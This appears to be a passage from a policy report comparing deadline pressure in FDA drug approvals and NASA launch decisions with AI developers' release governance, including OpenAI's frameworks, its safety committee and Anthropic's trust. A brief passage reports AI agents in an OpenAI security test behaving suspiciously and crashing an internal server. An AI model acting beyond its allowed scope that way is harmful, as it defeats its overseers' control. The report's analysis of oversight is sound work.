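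Three of the same FDA officials co-wrote a later paper, *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017), which used an internal database of 219 drugs. Again, approval close to the deadline did not predict a new black-box warning or a withdrawal. Priority drugs were 3.51 times as likely as others to receive a new warning. Priority status is a plausible confounder because, as Mezher (2017) explained in *FDA Officials*, doctors accept more risk from a drug for a serious illness. But Carpenter and his colleagues had already adjusted for it.

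The 2017 paper is weaker evidence against a deadline effect than it appears. It covered only drugs submitted after 20 November 1997, which excludes three of the five deadline drugs on the FDA's withdrawal list (Baycol, Rezulin and Raxar). With only 11 withdrawals in its sample, it could easily have missed a real effect. The paper also concluded that reviewers might be unable to foresee these safety problems from the data available before approval. That goes too far, because it tested characteristics that are easy to quantify, such as trial size, and an experienced reviewer with another month might notice something those variables don't capture.

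A study by a separate team, *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017), supported Carpenter's findings. It followed 222 drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Drugs approved near a deadline had later safety events at 1.9 times the rate of the others (confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05). Most of the safety events in the study were warnings or safety announcements, and only three were withdrawals, so the result is weak evidence about the most serious failures.

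Downing's team also found that psychiatric drugs had almost four times the rate of safety events. Eight of the 19 warnings in the FDA's comparison group were for psychiatric drugs, such as antidepressants and antipsychotics, while none of the 10 in the deadline group were. This imbalance may help explain why the FDA's simple percentages showed a smaller difference than Carpenter's adjusted analysis. Comparing drugs for similar diseases would remove some of it.

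The evidence that approvals bunch before deadlines is strong, and the FDA criticized the safety findings rather than the timing findings. Approvals near a deadline more likely than not led to somewhat more safety problems, since an independent team found the same pattern in a partly different set of drugs. The size of the effect is uncertain, and neither 3.27 nor 6.92 is a reliable estimate of it. There is particularly little evidence on withdrawals.

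Downing and colleagues found that drugs reviewed in less than 200 days had about half the rate of safety events. According to KFF Health News' *Nearly 1 In 3 Recent FDA Drug Approvals*, the researchers speculated that the FDA approves some drugs sooner because their applications contain clearer evidence of safety. Reviewers who finish quickly may have no remaining questions, while those who approve a drug on the last permitted day may have run out of time to ask theirs.

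### December, month-ends and holidays

The FDA's deadlines are formal and tied to money. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) looked for similar surges in approvals where no rule set a deadline. They collected several thousand approvals dating back to 1980 from the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan, China and South Korea.

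December accounted for 15 percent of drug approvals in the United States and 21 percent elsewhere, compared with the roughly 8 percent expected if approvals were spread evenly across months. Approvals also rose in the last 10 days of each month. They surged in the week before Thanksgiving only in the United States. Approvals in the Asian countries surged before Lunar New Year, but those in the United States and Europe did not.

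Cohen and his colleagues concluded that regulators were finishing pending work before a natural break. They knew of no country that formally judged its regulators on their output by December. The FDA's reporting year ends in September, so an official there trying to meet an annual quota would have hurried then. The best evidence for their conclusion is that approvals surged in each region before its own holiday, which few other explanations would account for. The December figures from outside the United States are less certain, because the researchers used the date a drug was first registered or launched, and companies may have their own reasons to launch before the year ends.

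Drugs approved in December had about 20 percent more reported adverse effects than comparable drugs, in both the United States and the European Union. The American estimate was only marginally significant once the researchers compared drugs for the same disease approved in the same year. Drugs approved at the end of a month also had more reports, as did drugs approved in the United States in the week before Thanksgiving. When December's share of the year's American approvals was 9 percentage points higher, each December drug had about 10 percent more reports.

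The effect remained after adjusting for how much each drug was used in the United States, which matters because widely used drugs produce more reports. Drugs approved in December were no more novel than others, which suggests that regulators were not saving their hardest cases for the end of the year. Companies also did not seem to be timing their applications to catch tired reviewers. Drugs with December deadlines had no more reports than others, so the problem was limited to drugs that regulators actually approved that month.

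A regulator could finish pending reviews just as quickly by refusing drugs. Cohen and colleagues suggested that approval is easier because politicians and the press count approvals, while a refusal brings immediate complaints from the company and perhaps from patients. Harm from an approved drug may take years to appear.

The researchers estimated that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year in the United States and the European Union. To get the lower figure, they multiplied about 77 December approvals a year by 1,200 adverse reports for a typical drug, a 20 percent increase in reports, and the 7.6 percent of American reports that involve a death. The calculation is rough at best, because a report records someone's suspicion that a drug caused harm, and many of the patients were already seriously ill.

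### Spreading approvals out and checking them again

Cohen and his colleagues proposed two remedies. The first is to spread approvals more evenly, for example by limiting each month's total to twice the average of the previous 11 months. On average, this limit would not have affected the United States, where December had slightly less than twice the usual number. Elsewhere, about a third of December's approvals would have had to wait. A limit delays good drugs along with doubtful ones, and it improves safety only if reviewers keep working during the extra weeks.

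The researchers call the second remedy a "holding tank". Drugs approved at the end of a month or year, or just before a long holiday, would not go on sale immediately. The regulator would re-evaluate them after the rush, perhaps in early January, before giving final permission.

Re-review is the better idea because it applies only to the suspect decisions and adds scrutiny as well as time. It would also produce evidence that existing research lacks if the regulator re-reviewed a random sample of unhurried approvals alongside the rushed ones and compared how often each group needed a correction. The main danger is that the first reviewers become less careful, knowing that someone will check their work. Different people should do the second review, since those who approved the drug will already view it favourably.

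An AI developer could treat any approval granted in the last few days before a planned launch as provisional and have other staff re-examine it before release. The company would then have to avoid promising a launch date that leaves no time for this second review.

### An independent gate with its own calendar

Moving a release decision outside the company removes the developer's interest in the launch, but the outside reviewer still has a budget, a workload and holidays that can create schedule pressure. The FDA's deadlines could cause trouble even if the agency did not favour drug companies, because it knew that a late decision would be obvious and expensive, while a poor label might go unnoticed for years. Cohen's results suggest that removing the formal deadline would not be enough, because reviewers also set informal ones for themselves.

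The FDA's clock has an advantage over a launch date because it starts when the application arrives, so a company that finishes its trials late doesn't reduce the time for review. OpenAI's testers had no such protection when they compressed their work on GPT-4o into a week. An AI developer could guarantee its reviewers a minimum period that begins when they receive the finished model, and restart it if the model changes substantially, much as the FDA can extend its deadline for major amendments.

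The FDA's funding depended on meeting deadlines, but it faced no comparable financial penalty for decisions it later had to correct. A developer that measures how quickly its safety team finishes should also track the faults that emerge after release, so that it doesn't judge reviewers on speed alone. With only a few releases a year, it could not expect to detect a deadline effect statistically, since the effect in drug approvals was long disputed even with data on several hundred drugs. But it could check whether reviewers had seen a warning sign of each fault and had no time to pursue it.

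### The benefits of faster approval

These studies count the harm drugs cause after approval, but not the good they do by arriving sooner. A paper from the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, argued that a strict regulator can deprive patients of helpful treatments and discourage companies from developing new ones. Carpenter and his colleagues accepted that the deadlines might have done more good than harm. Cohen and his colleagues wrote that if regulators are normally too cautious, a laxer review could improve public health even though it causes more adverse effects.

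Whether rushing to meet a deadline is worthwhile depends partly on how many lives the drug saves. Suppose, hypothetically, that meeting the deadline brings a drug to market two months earlier but raises the chance of a serious labelling mistake from 5 to 15 percent, and that such a mistake causes 500 deaths. Rushing then causes 50 extra deaths on average. If the drug saves 1,200 lives a year, two months of earlier use save 200, so rushing is worthwhile. If it saves 120 a year, the extra two months save only 20, so rushing causes more deaths on average than it prevents.

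A regulator that considers its standards too strict should therefore relax them for the most valuable drugs at any time of year, because a drug does not become more valuable in the week before Thanksgiving.

The studies also leave out the drugs that regulators refused, because they lacked usable data on them. Hurried reviewers may have rejected some good drugs or sent them back with more questions, and patients would then have waited longer because of a deadline meant to help them. The research therefore offers some evidence on how deadlines affect false passes, but almost none on how they affect false stops.

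## NASA launch decisions from Challenger to Starliner

NASA, the US space agency, has had far fewer disasters than the hundreds of drug approvals that researchers could compare, but investigators have reconstructed the decisions behind them in much more detail. Researchers rarely knew what the drug reviewers had said to each other. NASA also reorganised its reviews after its accidents, so its history gives some idea of which reforms last.

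### The night before Challenger

The space shuttle was a reusable spacecraft that took off with the help of two solid-fuel boosters. About two weeks before each launch, NASA held a flight readiness review. Contractors certified their parts in writing, and three levels of NASA managers reviewed them in turn.

NASA followed this procedure for Challenger's last flight, in January 1986. But the Rogers Commission's official *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* found no mention, in several inches of readiness paperwork, of trouble with the O-rings, the rubber seals in the boosters' joints. Since 1982, NASA had listed these seals as parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle. After finding serious damage on a 1985 flight, it had also imposed a launch constraint, which applied to safety problems serious enough to justify not launching. Lawrence Mulloy,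 who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, waived the constraint for six flights in a row. The two most senior levels of launch managers did not know about it.

On 27 January, NASA cancelled that day's launch because of high winds and rescheduled it for the next morning, when the forecast was about 26°F (−3°C). Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, asked for a teleconference, where they argued that cold O-rings would seal more slowly. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, compared it to shoving a brick instead of a sponge into a crack. On the coldest previous launch, with the O-rings at 53°F (12°C), hot gas had blown past the first seal and left black soot. Thiokol's vice president for engineering, Robert Lund, recommended not launching below 53°F.

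NASA's objections had some merit. Soot had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F, and Boisjoly could not quantify the danger, although he had been trying to get better data since October. Mulloy objected to creating a new launch criterion on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one, and said it might delay launches until April. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch against it.

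In practice, Thiokol could have stopped the launch. Its managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they realised nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior executive present, told Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers, including Lund, made the final decision without the engineers. They told NASA that the data were inconclusive and that they now recommended launching.

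Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol, which made the shuttle's solid rocket motors, had reversed its recommendation against launching at the urging of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, to accommodate a major customer. But Jerald Mason, a Thiokol senior vice president, testified that the NASA officials' comments had made little difference to him.

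The officials with final responsibility for the launch had not heard about the argument. Mulloy thought it had been resolved and was a matter for his own level, and his superior, Stanley Reinartz, chose not to pass it on. The launch director later testified that he would not have launched had he known. No safety official could have told him because, as the Rogers Commission found, nobody had thought to invite one to the teleconference.

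### Who had to prove what

Lund told the commission why he had changed his mind. Thiokol normally had to convince Marshall that its boosters were ready, but that evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." He had not noticed this reversal until days later.

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose NASA would accept a 1 in 100 chance of losing a shuttle, and the evidence is consistent with anything from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10. The shuttle stays on the ground if the launch team has to show that the risk is below the limit, but flies on the same evidence if the objectors have to show that it is above. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that Boisjoly could never have proved that the seals would fail, since five of them held even on Challenger's last flight.

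Rockwell, the contractor that built the shuttle's orbiter, had the same difficulty the next morning. Ice covered much of the launch tower, and Rockwell told NASA that it could not assure that the shuttle was safe to fly. NASA's managers took this as a reservation and continued. The commission found Rockwell's advice ambiguous and determined that ice had not caused the accident. But if NASA had required a clear statement that the shuttle was safe to fly, Rockwell's answer would have been enough to delay the launch.

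No one can prove that a spacecraft is completely safe, so a review needs a more practical standard. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, argued that NASA should launch only in conditions for which the booster was qualified. He understood why NASA disputed the 53-degree limit, but not how it could accept a launch below 40°F, the lowest temperature in the booster's specification. Mulloy answered that the 40-degree limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which a cold night would hardly change. The criterion had been written in advance, but Mulloy, who wanted to launch, was free to interpret it.

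An AI developer could adopt McDonald's standard by requiring the launching team to show that its tests cover the final model and the way customers will use it. Reviewers would not then have to show that an untested difference was dangerous.

### Schedule pressure or familiar damage

The Rogers Commission documented strong pressure on NASA to fly more often. The agency flew nine missions in 1985, had scheduled 15 for 1986 and aimed for 24 a year by 1990. It held Challenger's readiness review while the previous shuttle was still in orbit, so the review could not consider the O-ring damage that inspectors found after that flight. But the commission found no evidence that anyone outside NASA had pressed the agency to launch Challenger.

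The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a rival explanation in a book published ten years after the accident, which Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* discusses. She argued that engineers and managers had come to regard O-ring damage that the design did not allow as normal, and that the managers had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. For years, the engineers and managers had found damaged O-rings, analysed them, concluded that some margin of safety remained, and flown again. Each successful flight made the next one easier to justify. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". On her account, the people on the teleconference were following their usual rules, which required numbers that Boisjoly did not have.

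Inspectors found O-ring damage in the shuttle's main booster joints only once in the first nine flights, but on more than half of the flights from the tenth to the twenty-fifth. Nobody analysed the trend, though the head of quality assurance at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center said afterwards that it "jumps off the page". The likely cause was a stronger leak test, meant to show that the seals were sound, which had been blowing holes in the putty that protected them. Even Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the booster's manufacturer who opposed the Challenger launch, had been comfortable with flying in normal weather. NASA had also just called off a launch attempt because of wind, so its managers were willing to lose a day.

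Waiting for the wind to drop meant a much shorter delay than accepting Thiokol's 53-degree limit, if that limit could have delayed launches until spring. Mulloy complained that people had quoted his remark about April out of context, but even in his own version he gave the schedule as a reason to question the limit. In the first call that afternoon, Thiokol had favoured waiting only until noon or later. NASA might have found a request for a few hours' delay easier to accept than a new rule for every flight.

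The two explanations are compatible. In a passage the Columbia Accident Investigation Board later quoted, Feynman wrote that when engineering cannot keep up with a launch schedule, people alter the criteria "subtly, and often with apparently logical arguments", so they can still certify flights in time. Schedule pressure could have shaped what NASA accepted over several years, even if no one felt much of it the night before the launch. If so, postponing one launch would not have corrected the managers' belief that the damage was acceptable. Someone outside the booster project needed to track the damage from flight to flight.

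### Columbia and the date on the screen saver

After Challenger, NASA created a safety office at its headquarters. NASA reported that it had also moved quality staff at two centres out of the engineering departments they checked, and that it expected its safety workforce to grow by about 24 percent in 1987. But the office never received the direct authority over safety that the Rogers Commission had recommended, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). Each space centre kept its own safety organisation, which reported to the centre's director.

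The board was investigating the loss of the shuttle Columbia, which broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing its crew of seven. During the launch, insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and struck the left wing. The design requirements prohibited the tank from shedding debris, but debris had hit the shuttle on every flight, and managers had come to regard it as a maintenance problem. In October 2002, foam from the same part of the tank struck a booster. The first recommendation was to classify this as an in-flight anomaly, as NASA had done with earlier known losses from that area. Managers instead recorded it as a less serious "action" due after the next launch, then postponed the due date until after Columbia's launch.

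The Columbia Accident Investigation Board linked such decisions to a fixed date. NASA had promised to launch a section of the International Space Station on 19 February 2004 and feared losing political support for the station if it missed that date. Meeting it required ten flights in less than 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the date, and typically more than half the slides in the shuttle and station managers' monthly briefings to the head of NASA were about the time left in the schedule.

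The date had been realistic when NASA approved it in 2001. By December 2002, managers expected to miss it by one to two months even with holiday work and a third shift, but they kept the target. They were also skipping or postponing some tests they had previously called requirements. Senior managers told the board there had been no undue pressure, but staff said there had, and the board believed the staff. Columbia's mission did not go to the station, but NASA planned to modify the orbiter for station flights as soon as it returned.

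While Columbia was in orbit, Linda Ham, the manager leading the mission team, asked mostly about what the foam strike meant for the next launch. She called the earlier argument for flying despite the foam "lousy", although she had not questioned it at the review where she heard it. As before the Challenger accident 17 years earlier, the burden of proof had shifted to the engineers. Those who wanted photographs of the wing had to show that the photographs were necessary, which was hard to do without having them.

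The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for funding and could do little detailed analysis of their own. It recommended an independent technical authority, a body of engineers outside the programme with sole power to waive technical requirements. The authority would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

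This would have taken two important decisions away from the people trying to launch: Mulloy's waivers in 1985 and the classification of the foam strike in 2002. Its weakness is that a body with no responsibility for the schedule has little reason to avoid needless delays. That was a small risk at NASA in 2003, but it would matter more in an organisation that already stopped too many launches.

### Discovery's two refusals

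Three years after the loss of Columbia, NASA was again divided over foam. Engineers feared that ice-frost ramps, pieces of foam covering some brackets on Discovery's fuel tank, could break off and hit the shuttle. NASA's chief engineer, Chris Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, voted to postpone the July 2006 launch until the agency could redesign the ramps. Spaceflight Now reported that this would be the first shuttle flight with a system formally classed as an "unacceptable risk".

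At the end of the readiness review, senior managers signed a certificate containing the words "I concur with proceeding with this mission". Scolese and O'Connor crossed out those words before signing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch*. Scolese wrote that he remained "no go" because NASA might lose the shuttle, but that he did not intend to appeal. If foam damaged Discovery, the crew could take shelter on the space station and wait for another spacecraft. In a joint statement (NASA, 2006), both men said they believed the crew could return safely.

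NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, disagreed that the foam was a "probable/catastrophic" threat and approved the launch (Harwood, *Safety chief, top engineer discuss shuttle decision*, 2006). Besides the two dissenters, an engineering group drawn from three space centres considered the risk unacceptable and warned that a catastrophe could easily happen "in the life of the program" (NASASpaceflight, *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread*, 2006).

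That phrase may explain part of the disagreement. If each flight had a 1 percent chance of disaster, for example, the chance of at least one disaster in 20 flights would be about 18 percent. A manager could reasonably accept the risk for one flight while engineers worked on a redesign, but not for every remaining flight.

Discovery launched on 4 July and returned safely, but that does little to settle who was right. The review had clearly improved since Challenger, because the objections reached the person in charge and nobody could mistake them for approval. But Scolese and O'Connor had only recorded their dissent. With a kill right, either could have kept Discovery on the ground until he was satisfied. An appeal would not have given them that power, because Griffin ran the agency.

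The two men might not have stopped the launch even if they had had the right to. It is easier to vote against a launch when the vote will not stop it, and neither man thought the crew was in serious danger. The shuttle was still worth protecting, since recovering from the Challenger disaster had cost the country $12 billion. Recording dissent also makes the decision maker clearly responsible for overriding it, which may discourage careless overrides. It offers much less protection against a leader who has considered the objection and sincerely disagrees.

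Griffin's override was easier to defend because the crew could have sheltered on the space station. An AI developer that overrules its safety reviewers usually can't offer the public a similar refuge.

### Starliner's empty return

Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, to the space station in June 2024 on its first crewed flight. Several thrusters failed on the way. CGTN (2026) reported that NASA extended the mission, planned for 8 to 14 days, while engineers reviewed flight data and ran ground tests.

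Boeing was confident that Starliner could bring the astronauts home. In August 2024, NASA decided to return it empty, saying that uncertainty about the thrusters and disagreement among experts meant the capsule did not meet NASA's requirements for carrying people. Unlike in the Challenger decision, doubt counted against the flight. NASA also had another way to bring the crew back. It left two seats empty on the next capsule from SpaceX, Boeing's rival, and the astronauts returned in it in March 2025.

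Starliner landed safely without its astronauts, so they would probably have survived the trip. NASA could still have been right to keep them off it, because even a capsule too dangerous for a crew would usually land safely.

NASA's later investigation was much more critical of how the mission had reached that point. NASA administrator Jared Isaacman said in February 2026 that the most troubling failure was in decision making and leadership, at both NASA and Boeing. He said more than 30 launch attempts had caused "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue", according to Michigan Public (2026). Each postponement may have been sensible, but together they seem to have made people less willing to postpone again.

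Besides facing schedule pressure, NASA wanted two companies that could carry its astronauts, and this wish at times overrode technical concerns about Starliner, Aerospace America reported. The aim was reasonable, since having a second company saved this mission. But it gave NASA, which was supposed to judge Boeing's capsule, a strong interest in approving it. The agency had accepted thruster faults on earlier flights as unexplained anomalies, according to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026), much as it had accepted damaged O-rings and falling foam.

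NASA also did not at first classify the flight as a serious mishap. Isaacman called this a mistake and blamed internal pressure to keep Boeing in the programme and flights on schedule, according to ClickOrlando's *NASA boss blasts Boeing, agency managers for Starliner's botched astronaut flight* (2026).

### Why only one of the four stopped

| Decision | Independence | Burden of proof | Power to stop | Safe alternative |
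|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch Challenger, 1986 | Thiokol depended on NASA as a customer, and no safety staff took part | Engineers had to show danger | Thiokol had it in practice and gave it up | Wait for warmer weather |
| Launch Columbia, 2003 | Safety staff depended on the programme for money | Managers assumed that foam was not a danger | Programme managers and their superiors | Delay the launch and fix the foam |
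| Launch Discovery, 2006 | Both dissenters worked outside the shuttle programme | Disputed, and the administrator rejected the risk rating | The administrator | Delay, or shelter on the station if damaged |
| Return Starliner's crew, 2024 | NASA decided instead of Boeing, but wanted Boeing to succeed | Boeing's capsule had to be shown safe | NASA's leaders | Return with SpaceX |

Thiokol could have stopped Challenger's launch by repeating its recommendation not to launch, but it was not independent enough to withstand its customer's displeasure. Before Discovery's launch, Scolese and O'Connor were independent enough to refuse in writing, but they couldn't stop it. A safety review needs a person or body with both independence and the power to stop a launch. The technical authority that the Columbia board proposed would have come closest.

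Starliner's return suggests that a good alternative can partly make up for limited independence. NASA wanted Boeing to succeed and still declined to bring the astronauts home in its capsule, perhaps because they could return another way. But an alternative existed in every case, so availability alone can't explain the different decisions. Before the Challenger launch in 1986, managers could have waited for warmer weather, which would have been far simpler than arranging seats on another spacecraft. They saw no need to wait because they had not accepted that the cold was dangerous.

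Four decisions are too few to show how much each condition mattered. The decision about Starliner's return also differed from the other three because the thrusters had already visibly failed and NASA's leaders remembered both shuttle accidents.

### The launches nobody investigates

Accident investigators search the records for warnings already knowing the outcome. As with the testers' unease about OpenAI's flattering update, how much an objection should count depends on how often people also objected before launches that went well. Columbia's last flight was the 113th shuttle mission and the second to end in disaster. Suppose engineers had strongly objected before both disasters and before 5 percent of the 111 safe flights. About a quarter of the flights they objected to would then have ended in disaster. If they had objected before half of the safe flights, the figure would be 3 or 4 percent.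 The accident reports do not give the actual share of safe flights that drew strong objections.

Launches that succeed after a short delay are seldom examined afterward. *STS-115 Lightning Hot Seat* (Kummer and Stevens, 2016), a NASA case study of the shuttle launch that followed Discovery's, is an exception. Lightning and other problems delayed that launch from its planned date of 27 August 2006. A release reviewer could learn more from a collection of such cases, including unnecessary delays, than from another account of Challenger.

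## Who can stop a release under the published frameworks

At most AI developers, safety reviewers advise and an executive decides whether to release a model. NASA's chief engineer and head of safety were in the same position before the shuttle Discovery's launch in 2006, when they could write "no go" on a form but couldn't stop the launch. The main exception among AI developers is OpenAI, where a board committee can stop a release and has twice formally asked for a delay.

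The table compares OpenAI's rules with Anthropic's. "Silent" means that neither of OpenAI's two frameworks addresses the point. Some entries for Anthropic come from its 2025 policy, because Anthropic describes the governance commitments in its July 2026 edition as similar to earlier ones.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the final decision? | "the CEO or a person designated by them"; silent on who sets the launch date | In the 2025 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
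| Who writes and changes the criterion? | Staff set the test thresholds, and leadership decides on changes to the framework | In the 2025 policy, the same two officers proposed changes and the board approved them |
| Must someone show safety, or danger? | Danger first; past a threshold, safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk | The company explains whether benefits justify risks; a "strong argument" for safety is a recommendation to the industry |
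| Who can overrule a negative finding? | Leadership; OpenAI keeps an internal record but need not publish the finding | In the 2025 policy, the two officers had the final say on releases |
| Is there a minimum testing time? | Silent, and no rule moves the date if evidence is late | None among the safeguards it plans at each threshold |
| Must written evidence exist before release? | Yes, internally; public details appear "when a model launches" | A full Risk Report can come after the model |

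### OpenAI's two frameworks

When it published the Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The newer framework covers any incident that kills more than 50 people or costs over $1 billion, a much lower threshold than the older one's. It also covers the use of AI to manipulate people, for example in elections.

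The advocacy group Not For Private Gain (2026), which opposed OpenAI's recent restructuring, calls the newer framework "watered-down". The newer framework lacks the older one's rule about halting development at the Critical threshold, and it mostly covers OpenAI's publicly released models. Breaking the newer framework can bring penalties in California, so the group doubts OpenAI's commitment to rules that appear only in the older one.

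That is a reasonable worry, but one of the group's examples is weak. The group objects that under the newer framework OpenAI "may" consult outside experts, whereas the older one provides for outside testing. But under the older framework, OpenAI commits to outside tests of a model's abilities only if it thinks a release warrants them, and then only "when available and feasible". A company in a hurry could easily decide that a three-week outside test was not feasible.

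The newer framework leaves the chief executive's role unchanged but requires OpenAI to write down why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning might no longer hold. In the escalation experiments, people who approved a project as an option reacted more strongly to later bad news, and listing these conditions could have a similar effect. However, OpenAI does not promise to withdraw a model if one of the conditions occurs. For models covered by European law, it promises to reassess the risk and update its report as appropriate.

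### The executive who decides

OpenAI's chief executive makes the go/no-go decision and is also responsible for providing the resources to carry out the framework. The same person can therefore decide how much to spend on safeguards and whether the result is good enough. Neither framework prevents that person from also setting the launch date. OpenAI's leaders set the launch date for GPT-4o before testing began.

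OpenAI could address this without rewriting the rule, because the chief executive may designate someone else to decide and could choose a person with no responsibility for the launch or its revenue. The chief executive would still have appointed that person, however, and could presumably take the decision back.

Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the release decision belonged to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. Anthropic committed to appointing such an officer in the policy's first version, in 2023, according to GovAI. In October 2024 it gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Kaplan could understand the test results as well as almost anyone, but as a founder who leads the company's science, he was not an independent check on its releases.

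Requiring two people to agree to a release gives some protection if either can block it by refusing, but much less if the chief executive prevails when they disagree. There is no well-known case of a Responsible Scaling Officer blocking a release. Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, but that doesn't show who insisted on it.

Fairly good evidence supports separating the decision from the project. New decision makers did best in the experiment with executives, and established drug companies, where senior people choose among many candidates, were more selective than small ones. OpenAI's chief executive and Anthropic's two officers are not separate from the project in this sense, though OpenAI's board committee comes closer to being so.

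### Advisers whom the chief executive appoints

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of company leaders from different departments. The chief executive, or the person designated to decide, appoints its members for one-year terms, can reappoint them, and appoints the chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. OpenAI says reappointment preserves knowledge and rotation brings in fresh perspectives.

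Both are sensible aims, but the arrangement makes the advisers dependent on the person they advise. Someone who argues against a launch may later need the chief executive's approval to stay in the group, which can influence their advice even if nobody threatens them. A longer, non-renewable term, with removal only by the board, would help. Members still wouldn't be fully independent, since they also have ordinary jobs at the company and may hope for promotion.

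The chair's authority could also hide disagreement. If four of seven members want to hold back a model and the chair does not, the group can still recommend release. OpenAI keeps a record of the group's decision and reasoning, but the framework doesn't require a vote or a note of who disagreed. NASA's certificate for Discovery was better in this respect because it showed the two refusals.

The group still has influence. It approves the scenarios that OpenAI uses to decide which abilities are dangerous, and it can ask an outside expert to assess the evidence. Employees can ask for a summary of its recommendation, so an executive who overruled the group could expect some staff to find out. That may restrain a chief executive more than anything else in the procedure, because OpenAI's safety researchers seem to have mattered a lot in 2026.

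It is not publicly known whether the group has ever prevented a release. Public accounts of the decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra did not include the group's recommendation.

OpenAI gives its staff more power to stop a training run than a release. Under its 30-minute rule for security alarms, on-call teams can pause the run without an executive's agreement. OpenAI aims to issue the alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, so the run could continue for about an hour before being paused. A comparable rule for releases would let the advisory group hold a model until someone had addressed a specified concern.

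### The committee that has delayed models

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, which oversees the company that develops and sells its models. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. Not For Private Gain reports that Kolter, testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, described "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that the committee's questions or requests for more data had also caused delays on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back.

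Kolter's testimony is the clearest evidence from any of these developers that an internal oversight body has delayed models. Neither request for a delay can have been about GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI cancelled months after the trial. Kolter did not say which models the committee delayed, for how long or why, so it is hard to know how much OpenAI lost by waiting. The lack of resistance may mean that executives respect the committee, or that it asked for only a few days when no rival was close.

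The informal delays may matter more than the two formal ones. When a director asks for missing data, the company can postpone a launch without anyone having to call the model unsafe. But such delays leave little trace, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the committee asks fewer questions when a launch is urgent.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more formal power than the Preparedness Framework suggests. Six months after issuing the framework, OpenAI accepted, in the agreements that allowed it to restructure, that the committee could require safety measures up to and including halting a release. Directors also must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security matters.

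It is less clear whether the committee must approve a model before launch. Not For Private Gain says that the committee "supposedly" has an effective approval right. OpenAI has not explained how it interprets "safety and security" for this purpose, and the document that defines the committee's authority is not public. The distinction matters most under schedule pressure, because a launch that needs approval has to wait for a director who is still reading on launch day, while one that the committee can only halt goes ahead unless the directors act in time.

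The committee's independence is also incomplete. As of September 2026, Kolter was the only director of the nonprofit who did not sit on the company's board. The restructuring agreements required a second such director by late October, and OpenAI had not yet named one. It had added David Vélez and Robin Vince, who both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers, to both boards. They might want new models released early, but they might also want them to be reliable.

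The committee's members are part-time directors, and there is no public sign that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company, so they depend on what executives and staff choose to report. Before the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a security test on 27 June but advised that stopping the test "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed its cyber tests three days later. The public doesn't know whether anyone told the committee at the time.

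Suppose, as an invented example, that the committee hears about 60 percent of serious problems and acts on 90 percent of those, so it stops 54 percent overall. If it acted on every problem it heard about, it would stop 60 percent. If it instead heard about 90 percent of problems and still acted on 90 percent of those, it would stop 81 percent. This suggests that a few full-time investigators, or a direct line from the testers to the committee, could be worth more than additional formal powers. OpenAI's earlier directors had the authority to dismiss Sam Altman but still struggled to learn which features of GPT-4 the safety board had approved.

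The evidence for giving reviewers a kill right is limited. It comes mainly from a few NASA decisions in which people who objected either lacked the power to stop the launch or gave way to a customer. Kolter's testimony adds some support, since this committee has real authority and has used it. Of the bodies at these developers, this committee comes closest to having a kill right.

### Anthropic's trust

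Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to keep the company to its public mission. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, so they are more independent of its profits than an executive with shares. Anthropic designed the trust to eventually choose a majority of the board, but choosing directors is a slow way to influence a launch that is a week away.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust three more specific powers. According to Anthropic, the trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report, the reviewers need its approval, and the company must brief it regularly. These changes should help with the problem that limits OpenAI's committee, since the trustees no longer have to rely entirely on the company's own account. The power to approve reviewers also makes it harder for executives to choose a friendly reviewer.

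None of this allows the trust to stop a particular model. The trust has a more direct say when Anthropic argues that its models add little to the risk from competitors' models, because it must approve that argument. An extra check is sensible here, since the argument is most tempting just after a rival's launch. But if the trust withheld approval, Anthropic could still try to justify the risk in another way.

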